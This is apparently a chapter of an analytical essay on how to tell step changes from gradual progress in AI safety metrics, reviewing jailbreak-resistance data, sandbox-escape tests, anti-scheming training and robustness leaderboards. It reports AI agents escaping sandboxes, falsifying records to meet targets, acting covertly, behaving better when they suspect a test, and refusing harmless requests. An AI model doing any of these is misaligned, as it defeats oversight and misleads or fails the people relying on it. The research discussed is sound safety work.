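Sampling error can't explain a rise from 90% to 96%. With 5,000 steps per release, the standard error of the difference is about half a point, or somewhat more if failures cluster within tasks. This shows only that releases 5 and 6 differ. To call the difference a step change, we also need to know how much the gain normally varies from one release to the next.

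The other six changes in log-odds, each between two releases under the same grader, range from −0.12 to +0.45. They average 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the jump of 0.98 is about three standard deviations above that average. If these changes follow a normal distribution, and the company said beforehand that release 6 would be the unusual one, chance would produce a jump this large about 2% of the time, which makes the jump fairly good evidence. If an analyst instead picks out the largest of the seven changes from the finished chart, that probability rises to about 12%, and the jump is weak evidence.

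A change-point test allows for not knowing the date. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems choose experiments, uses a common version called a Chow scan. It works as follows:

1. Fit one straight line to all the data.
2. At every release date with at least three models on each side, fit one line to the models before it and another to those after it.
3. Calculate an F-statistic, which compares the improvement in fit with the scatter that remains.
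4. Place the break at the date with the largest F.

The scan found a clear break in December 2025, when a measure of how much compute good choices save began to grow faster.

With six releases, such a scan can test only one date, and it fits four parameters to six points. F must exceed 19 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With eight releases, the threshold for a single date falls to 6.9, but correcting for the choice among three possible dates raises it to about 13.

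The following table shows the chance of detecting a real jump with the simpler test above, which compares one change with all the others and has a 5% false alarm rate. The size of the jump is the excess over normal progress, measured in standard deviations of the normal variation between releases.

| Size of the jump | Six releases, date named in advance | Eight releases, date named in advance | Six releases, date unknown | Eight releases, date unknown |
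|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 48% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 66% | 77% | 24% | 32% |
| 4 | 85% | 93% | 40% | 56% |

Specifying the date of a suspected jump improves the chance of detecting it far more than waiting for two more releases does. Without a date, the test misses even a jump of four standard deviations in nearly half of eight-release records. Failing to find a jump in a short record is therefore weak evidence against the genius-insight model.

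These figures assume a normal distribution, which can't be confirmed from a short record. Without that assumption, an analyst can check only whether the named release shows the largest change. Eight releases give seven changes, so the probability of that happening by chance is one in seven. Reducing it to 5% takes 21 releases, or nearly seven years at one every four months.

Mitra ran into the same limit. With three attack runs per model, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results between two models, and two of those separate the models completely. The p-value therefore can't go below 2 in 20, or 0.10, however large the difference. The first version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, which Mitra withdrew after tracing them to an error in the code. A fourth run per model would have lowered the minimum to 2 in 70, or about 0.029.

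More data make a change in the pace of progress much easier to detect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. In its simulations, a doubling of the pace became detectable about three months after it began. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. A company with one safety score every four months won't have a new data point after three months.

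Slopes are no easier to judge than jumps. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) refitted a series on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation group METR had described as exponential. A pair of S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, also fitted the data. METR's curve predicted ever faster growth, while the S-curves predicted a plateau in the near future unless there was another breakthrough. Too few AI models were available at the time to tell which was right.

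A significant jump can also be small by historical standards. By AI Impacts' measure, the jump in the example puts the company only about 1.3 years ahead of its earlier trend, far short of the ten years that count as a substantial discontinuity. A ten-year threshold would exclude almost every jump on a chart that covers 28 months.

### Did a named idea cause it?

Suppose the company's researchers read a paper on resisting hidden instructions two months before release 6. The timing is weak evidence that the paper caused a change in the metric. If 12 notable safety papers appear a year at random times, a typical four-month gap between releases will contain about four. The chance that it contains none is e^(−4), or about 2%, so an analyst can find a paper to credit in about 98% of such gaps. Allowing for slow adoption makes a match even easier to find, because a paper from two years earlier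 could also be the cause.

A shorter list is more informative. If experts choose in advance the one idea a year that they expect to matter most, only 28% of gaps will contain one by chance. Even then, the publication date matters less than the date when the company adopts the idea.

A good prediction also includes where the improvement should appear. An idea about hidden instructions in documents should help the agent resist those instructions more than it helps the agent resist password temptations. If the agent resisted 90% of both before and now resists 99% of hidden instructions and 93% of password temptations, the pattern fits the idea. Equal improvement on both would suggest a more general cause, such as a better base model. Writing the prediction down before the test prevents anyone from adjusting it to fit the result.

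The strongest test is an ablation. The company retrains release 6 without the idea, and the share of safe steps falls from 96% to 94%, a loss of 43% of the jump on the log-odds scale. It could also add the idea to release 5. If that raises the score from 90% to 95%, the idea alone produces 76% of the jump. Both figures can be right because other changes in release 6 solve part of the same problem. The language model components that Gundlach and colleagues tested overlapped in a similar way. Companies should therefore report both experiments and treat the idea's share as a range.

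Each version should be trained several times, in case the results form two clusters and a single run lands in the wrong one. This is expensive, but a company can save money by repeating only the safety training or by using smaller models. With smaller models, though, an idea that works only at large scale would seem useless.

Outsiders usually can't do any of this. When Mitra found that one Gemma generation was easier to attack than the one before it, the possible causes included added image processing, different training data, a new method of learning from human preferences, and greater capability, which might give attackers more to exploit. Distinguishing between these causes would have required training details that Google had not released.

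### Does progress follow effort?

An idea that survives ablation might still have come from a surge of ordinary work, so the next check is to plot the metric against cumulative effort. Suppose the company put in 10,000 researcher-hours by release 1, another 10,000 before each of releases 2 to 5, and 30,000 before release 6. Chapter 2's power law, fitted to releases 1 and 5, gives b = 0.43, because the share of unsafe steps halved while effort grew fivefold. It predicts that 8.2% of steps in release 6 will be unsafe, compared with 9.2% if the company had put in only 10,000 hours before that release. The real figure is 4%, so tripling the work explains only a small part of the improvement. Under the power law, reaching 4% would have taken about 370,000 hours in those four months.

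This calculation depends on an assumption about how much work was done before the first release. If the company had already put in 100,000 hours by then, the later hours would add proportionally less to the total, so the same data would imply a much larger b and a prediction of 6.7% for release 6. The company itself may not know how many hours came before the first release, particularly if its methods came from universities or competitors.

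Data on developers' safety spending are scarce. Companies have a reason to keep their budgets secret, since competitors could learn their priorities from the figures. It is also unclear what counts as safety work. Learning from human preferences makes a chatbot both more useful and less harmful, and the same engineers, computers and contractors may serve both purposes. A company could therefore raise its reported safety spending by relabelling a team. Outsiders can count staff or published papers, but these counts leave out unpublished work, computing costs and, increasingly, the labour of AI agents.

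A company could avoid much of the secrecy problem by publishing an index of its effort, set to 100 at the first release, and keeping its definition of safety work fixed. Researchers running controlled experiments with AARs already have better effort data, because they can log every agent-hour.

### How much should a step change anyone's mind?

A step that passes all these checks still has to be compared with each model's predictions. Suppose the chance of at least one such step in a record of this length is 60% under the genius-insight model and 30% under the volume-driven model. Finding one then doubles the odds in favour of the genius-insight model, so even odds become two to one, or a 67% probability. If no step appears, even odds become four to seven, or 36%.

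The two probabilities are close because both models are flexible. A lucky experiment among thousands can produce a step under the volume-driven model, and the genius-insight model allows long periods without one. Three such steps would move even odds to eight to one if they were independent, but steps at three companies that adopted the same technique or switched to the same grader are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

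An unchecked step is much weaker evidence. If there is an even chance that a change of grader or something similar would have produced a step anyway, the probability of seeing one is 80% under the genius-insight model and 65% under the volume-driven model. Seeing a step then moves even odds only to about 1.2 to one in favor of the genius-insight model.

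## What have safety metrics shown so far?

Real safety data are much less complete than the invented examples in the last chapter. Most public series cover only a few models, and developers rarely publish how much work went into each model. The longest series covers programs that label pictures, not chatbots, but it is also the best for separating the effects of ideas, data and computing power.

### Time needed to defeat safeguards

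The UK's AI Security Institute attacks AI companies' safeguards so that the companies can fix the weaknesses. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which get a system to answer a whole range of harmful requests, and record how long the search takes. In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long.

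The Institute attributes progress of this kind to two techniques, Deliberative Alignment and Constitutional Classifiers, and to companies putting more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. Supporters of the genius-insight model can cite these techniques as evidence, while supporters of the volume-driven model can cite the added effort.

Greater capability seems to explain little of the variation in models' resistance to attack. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of it (R² = 0.097). The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources behind them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) likewise credits targeted investment by companies rather than smarter models.

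The low R² shows only that safeguards don't automatically improve with capability. Neither the genius-insight model nor the volume-driven model claims that they do, so the result doesn't favour the volume-driven model, even though it may seem to. The investments that Davies describes include separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, and building one takes both labour and an idea for a design that works.

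Two data points can't show the shape of a curve. If the time an attacker needs grows as cumulative safety effort to the power b, as in Chapter 2, effort would have had to grow about 42-fold in six months with b = 1, and about 1,800-fold with b = 0.5. Growth that fast is hard to believe for one company, so the result looks like a jump.

But the Institute doesn't say that the two systems came from the same company, and differences nearly as large exist at a single point in time. Davies says one model withstood attacks on biological misuse for about 5 hours and attacks on other harmful topics for about 10 minutes. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. A 40-fold difference between two systems could therefore come largely from which systems were compared rather than from six months of progress.

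The Institute measures resistance in a way that also tends to produce jumps. A publicly known attack broke the first system, but breaking the second required a new one. Routine patching could produce the whole jump, as with the chatbot with ten weaknesses in Chapter 3, because an expert needs only minutes to break a system until engineers have blocked the last published attack that works on it.

Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A company whose systems held out for 7 hours two years in a row would therefore have improved its safeguards. By December 2025, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

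### Two named techniques

The developers' own before-and-after figures come closer to an ablation, because they compare the same model with and without the technique.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a defense against jailbreaks. A language model uses a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, to write many example requests and answers. The researchers train separate classifiers on these examples to screen the chatbot's inputs and outputs. In a test with 10,000 computer-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.4 percentage points and the computation required by 24%.

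Deliberative Alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to think about them before it answers. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used a version of it to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

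Each technique therefore halved its error rate more than four times over, which would be a large step on a chart. These results are the best evidence for the genius-insight model in recent chatbot data, but they support only the claim that single contributions can be large. Companies had used classifiers to filter content for many years, and Anthropic had used a written constitution to train its models in 2022. Much of the new work went into producing examples and testing the result. In one trial of an early version, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break the classifiers.

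The true improvement may also be smaller than the covert-action figures suggest. The researchers found that models took fewer covert actions when they suspected a test, and couldn't rule out that this caused part of the decline.

Neither technique quickly improved defences across the whole field. Most of a year after both were published, the UK AI Security Institute still found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Companies also choose which products and topics get their best defences, so a technique can spread slowly even inside the company that invented it. A chart of the best-defended system on biological misuse would therefore show a steep improvement, much larger than the average over all systems and topics.

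### Seventy-two models and a robot nurse

Larger surveys give a better view of the field. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. An AI judge decided whether each response broke medical ethics.

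Across models released between January 2024 and April 2026, the average violation rate was 54%, with a range from 6% to 98%. Newer models tended to do better. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model had a lower rate than every older one.

Part of this trend comes from the difference between proprietary models, which had a median violation rate of 24%, and open-weight models, which had a median of 73%. Within each group, the correlation with release date was weaker, at −0.40 for proprietary models and −0.46 for open-weight models.

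The volume-driven model predicts gradual improvement, but a rank correlation gives almost no information about whether improvement was gradual or sudden. If each model had improved on the last by the same amount, the correlation would be −1. If all the models in the older half had scored 80% and all those in the newer half 20%, it would still be −0.87. Enough noise in the scores could weaken either correlation to −0.61.

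The data also don't show how much work went into each model. Among the downloadable models, larger ones were also safer, and size and release date had effects of similar strength. A later release date could reflect more safety research, better ideas, better training data or a mixture of all three. Further training on medical material, which takes a lot of work but isn't aimed at safety, made no clear difference. Only 7 of 14 medical models had lower violation rates than the general models they resembled.

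### When newer models do worse

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compared successive models in nine product families. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a target that conflicts with its rules. In one, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and it can alter the records of the others. One version of each scenario demands the result, while the other only makes it attractive. A panel of AI judges decides whether the agent deliberately broke the rules.

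| Product family | Older model | Newer model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| Minimax M | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

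Five successors improved and four got worse, about the split expected by chance. The average violation rate rose from 31% to 33%. Only the increases for Grok and GPT clearly exceed sampling noise. Violations by GLM, Minimax and Gemini became clearly less severe, though the drop in their number could be due to chance.

Claude Opus already scored close to zero in the older generation, so a curve of the best score so far would have almost no room to improve, while the average score would show no progress.

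Small changes to a scenario could also create or hide a step. The agents falsified data or otherwise broke the rules in 67% of runs when they prepared a journal submission, but in 4.5% when they did nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal. Replacing one kind of scenario with the other would produce a bigger change than any in the table.

Google's Gemma models also show a reversal. The attack success rates below come from the Mitra study that illustrated problems with graders in the last chapter.

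| Generation | Overall | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 83% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 2% | 53% |

Gemma 3 did worse than the generations before and after it in all three repetitions of the test. It also did worse when Mitra used plain harmful requests that had not been optimised by a program. These succeeded 5%, 5%, 11% and 5% of the time across the four generations. Two of the seven categories, cybercrime and misinformation, account for nearly all of the overall rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

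The most striking change is the fall in the cybercrime figure from 83% to 2%. Either an idea or a large batch of new training examples about cybercrime could have caused it. The misinformation figure fell much less, so whatever Google did seems to have been fairly narrow.

### Why reversals happen

Neither of the simple models in Chapter 2 predicts reversals, because both describe what researchers know, and researchers rarely forget an idea or an experimental result. But a safety metric measures a product. Developers train each new product afresh, with new data and aims, so it can be less safe than an earlier one.

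New capabilities can also make misbehaviour easier. Suppose each new generation's capabilities double the odds of a violation, and safety work cuts those odds by 60%. The odds then fall by 20% per generation. If the company does somewhat less safety work and cuts the odds by only 40%, they rise by 20%. The metric gets worse even though the safety work was useful and no knowledge was lost. Similarly, Li and colleagues speculate that making the small Qwen model unusually capable for its size left less room for safety training.

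Some reversals may be deliberate, because a company may accept a few more violations to make its model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Nakao and Takemoto also gave their 72 models harmless versions of the test instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused a third of them. Across all the models, those that refused more harmless instructions were no safer. But within the Claude family and within the Gemini family, the safer models refused considerably more of them (rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.82, with seven models in each family).

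Safety metrics can also move in opposite directions in one release. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, got the best score so far on Anthropic's broadest alignment test, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But its *System Card* (2026) reports that, as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. In long conversations, it handled the topic of biological weapons better than its predecessor but surveillance worse. For the later Mythos 5.2, thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that some measures of harmlessness slipped, though he suspects that the model is often right and the scoring rules are wrong.

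Supporters of the volume-driven model can account for these results by making safety depend on the amount of safety work relative to the growth of capabilities. That is reasonable, but the extra variable makes the model harder to test. Someone like Yudkowsky might say that reversals are typical of a field that patches symptoms without understanding the cause. This has some merit, because a real theory of why models misbehave should keep working when the product changes. But updates break things in mature engineering too, which is why software companies rerun old tests before every release.

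### Claude and the weakened sandbox

The most dramatic recent improvement is that AI agents less often leave their sandbox, the isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

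| Model | Date in 2026 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Early September | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | Late September | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Autumn | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% |

The first, third and last rows alone would look like one very large step. With Mythos 5.1 included, the rate falls by 0.9 halvings in about twelve weeks and then by 2.7 halvings in three weeks. But Opus 5.5 belongs to a different product line, and its predecessor, Opus 5, is missing from the series. Within the Mythos line alone, the second fall is 2.8 halvings in about ten weeks, almost four times as fast as the first. Three points are too few to tell whether this faster progress came in a step or along a steeper slope.

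Sampling error could easily explain the difference between 3.3% and 3.1%, but it explains none of the large falls. Exactly which behaviour the testers count matters more than sampling error. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test, or a very similar one, in more detail and distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from going on to misuse what is there.

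Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, a French account of their results, gives misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the four newest models. The rate has therefore halved at least four times since Mythos 5. But the newest models still looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Mythos 5 probably did so in at least three quarters, judging by its results in a related experiment described below. This second rate has halved only once or twice, so a chart of it would show a much smaller step.

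Anthropic's researchers find the decline hard to explain, Clubic reports, although they saw Mythos 5.2 use outside resources less and less during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. This suggests that training changed the behaviour, but doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. The newest models also mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers don't know how much of the models' caution comes from suspecting a test.

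Anthropic hasn't named any idea as the cause of the fall, and a burst of ordinary work is at least as plausible an explanation. During the summer, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had entered the systems of three real companies during security tests, after a partner made a configuration error. By September, it had extended its alignment tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, as it said when it released Opus 5.5. Engineers can fix an embarrassing problem through ordinary work when they have a good test for it. But Anthropic hasn't published how much work it did, so nobody outside the company can check this explanation.

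In the related experiment, researchers added a few paragraphs to the models' instructions, describing the sandbox and listing six rules. One rule was to stop and report when a task required access that the model didn't have. The models then left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often, and the newest ones did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. On a chart, this simple change would appear as a large step down.

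The same text helped Mythos 5 less, and the model still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios. A reminder to be responsible helped Nakao and Takemoto's 17 least safe models even less. Their average violation rate fell only from 90% to 85%, and one small medical model began to refuse nearly every harmless instruction. The reminder was much vaguer than Anthropic's rules, so the comparison is loose. Still, clear instructions may be one of the ideas described in Chapter 4 that gain value as models improve. People have given machines written rules for decades, but the rules only help a model that can understand them and is inclined to follow them.

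### Image classifiers since 2017

Image classifiers are programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make one mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people hardly notice, and researchers have tried to prevent this for more than a decade. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, tests defences with a standard set of attacks. In its best-known category, the classifier sorts small pictures into ten classes, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

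The table lists the main records up to 2024, starting with an ordinary classifier that has no defence.

| Date | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| – | No defence | 0% |
| June 2017 | Training on attacked pictures | 44% |
| January 2019 | A new training objective | 53% |
| May 2019 | 500,000 extra pictures without human labels | 60% |
| October 2020 | Larger networks and careful tuning | 66% |
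| March 2021 | Better ways of varying the training pictures | 67% |
| February 2023 | Millions of pictures from a better image generator | 71% |
| April 2024 | Scaling up according to fitted formulas | 74% |

The conclusion depends heavily on where the series starts. Madry, Makelov and colleagues set the 2017 record in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by generating strong attacks during training and teaching the classifier to label the altered pictures correctly. This method raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44%, about 60% of all the progress in the table, and the later records build on it. If the series starts in 2017 instead, no single change accounts for more than a third of the gain.

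The founding idea was not completely new, because other researchers had trained on attacked pictures since 2014, with weaker attacks. The later steps are also hard to attribute. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that stopping the 2017 method earlier in training matched the gains of nearly all the cleverer methods since then. Stopped early, the 2017 method reaches 53% on the leaderboard, the same as the new training objective of January 2019. A routine adjustment would therefore have produced the same rise from 44% to 53%.

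Data and computing power explain much of what followed. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained large networks that reached 66% with the 500,000 extra pictures and 57% without them. The pictures contributed about 9 points, as much as the biggest step after 2017. By 2023, researchers no longer needed to collect pictures, because image generators could make as many as they wanted. People working on a different problem had developed those generators, so part of the progress in robustness came from outside the field and would not appear in any count of the field's effort.

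The 2024 record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues. They fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size, the amount of data and computing power, then used them to choose a better combination. The volume-driven model describes this kind of predictable improvement, although the input here is computing power instead of research labour. The formulas also predict a plateau at about 90%, and reaching it would take an impractical amount of computing power. People do no better on the same attacked pictures, partly because some attacks make a picture look like something else.

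Progress has been slow for such a popular topic. Between 2017 and 2024, the error fell from 56% to 26%, or 1.1 halvings in almost seven years. If the total amount of work grew 100-fold over that period, b would be about 0.17, and the next halving would take about 65 times as much work as everything done so far. Supporters of the genius-insight model can reasonably say that the field had one big idea and hasn't had another since, while supporters of the volume-driven model can reply that the error kept falling anyway. The history fits Greenblatt's description of deep learning quite well, with one early change of approach followed by a long period of productive work on the pieces.

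The series looks this orderly only because RobustBench retested old defences with the same strong attacks. Many supposed breakthroughs failed such tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and defeated seven of them completely or partly. A chart of the figures that inventors reported would have shown several large steps in 2018, nearly all false. Chatbot safeguards have no comparable record, because companies change or withdraw old models and testers keep many attacks secret.

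### Do these metrics miss the hard part?

A supporter of the genius-insight model can accept every number in this chapter and still argue that none of them measures the part of alignment that needs genius. On this view, the hard part is knowing whether a system more capable than its overseers would stay safe when it could get away with misbehaving. The objection builds on Bowkis and colleagues' point (Chapter 1) that safety metrics are only proxies.

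Most of the series above are only distantly related to that question. The time needed to defeat a safeguard measures how well a company can stop criminals from misusing its model, not what the model would do by itself. The image classifier series track systems that have no plans. The sandbox tests come closest, but a model that always respects its limits could produce the same curve as one that respects them only when it suspects it is being tested.

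The objection is strong, but if the important ideas don't affect the metrics, the genius-insight model no longer predicts steps in the curves. Its supporters then can't cite the fall from 39% to 3% as evidence for it, and their opponents can't cite the gradual trend across 72 models to show that the hard part is getting easier.

Researchers have also learned to measure some things they once could not. Whether an AI would break out of its container was once mainly a subject for thought experiments, but Anthropic now has more than 1,700 scenarios for testing it. The weak-to-strong experiments in Chapter 3 gave researchers a way to score another such problem, how to supervise an AI smarter than its supervisors. But someone still has to judge whether those experiments resemble the real problem, and no experiment can fully settle that until the smarter AI exists.

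Carlsmith's view that building expert-level AI alignment researchers mainly requires more empirical work suggests another reply. If he is right, the metrics cover most of what human researchers need to do next, and the AIs could then help with the conceptual problems. But this only postpones the difficulty if people can't tell good conceptual work from bad. A company could have excellent scores on every test in this chapter and still have no reliable way to check a theory of alignment that its AI wrote.
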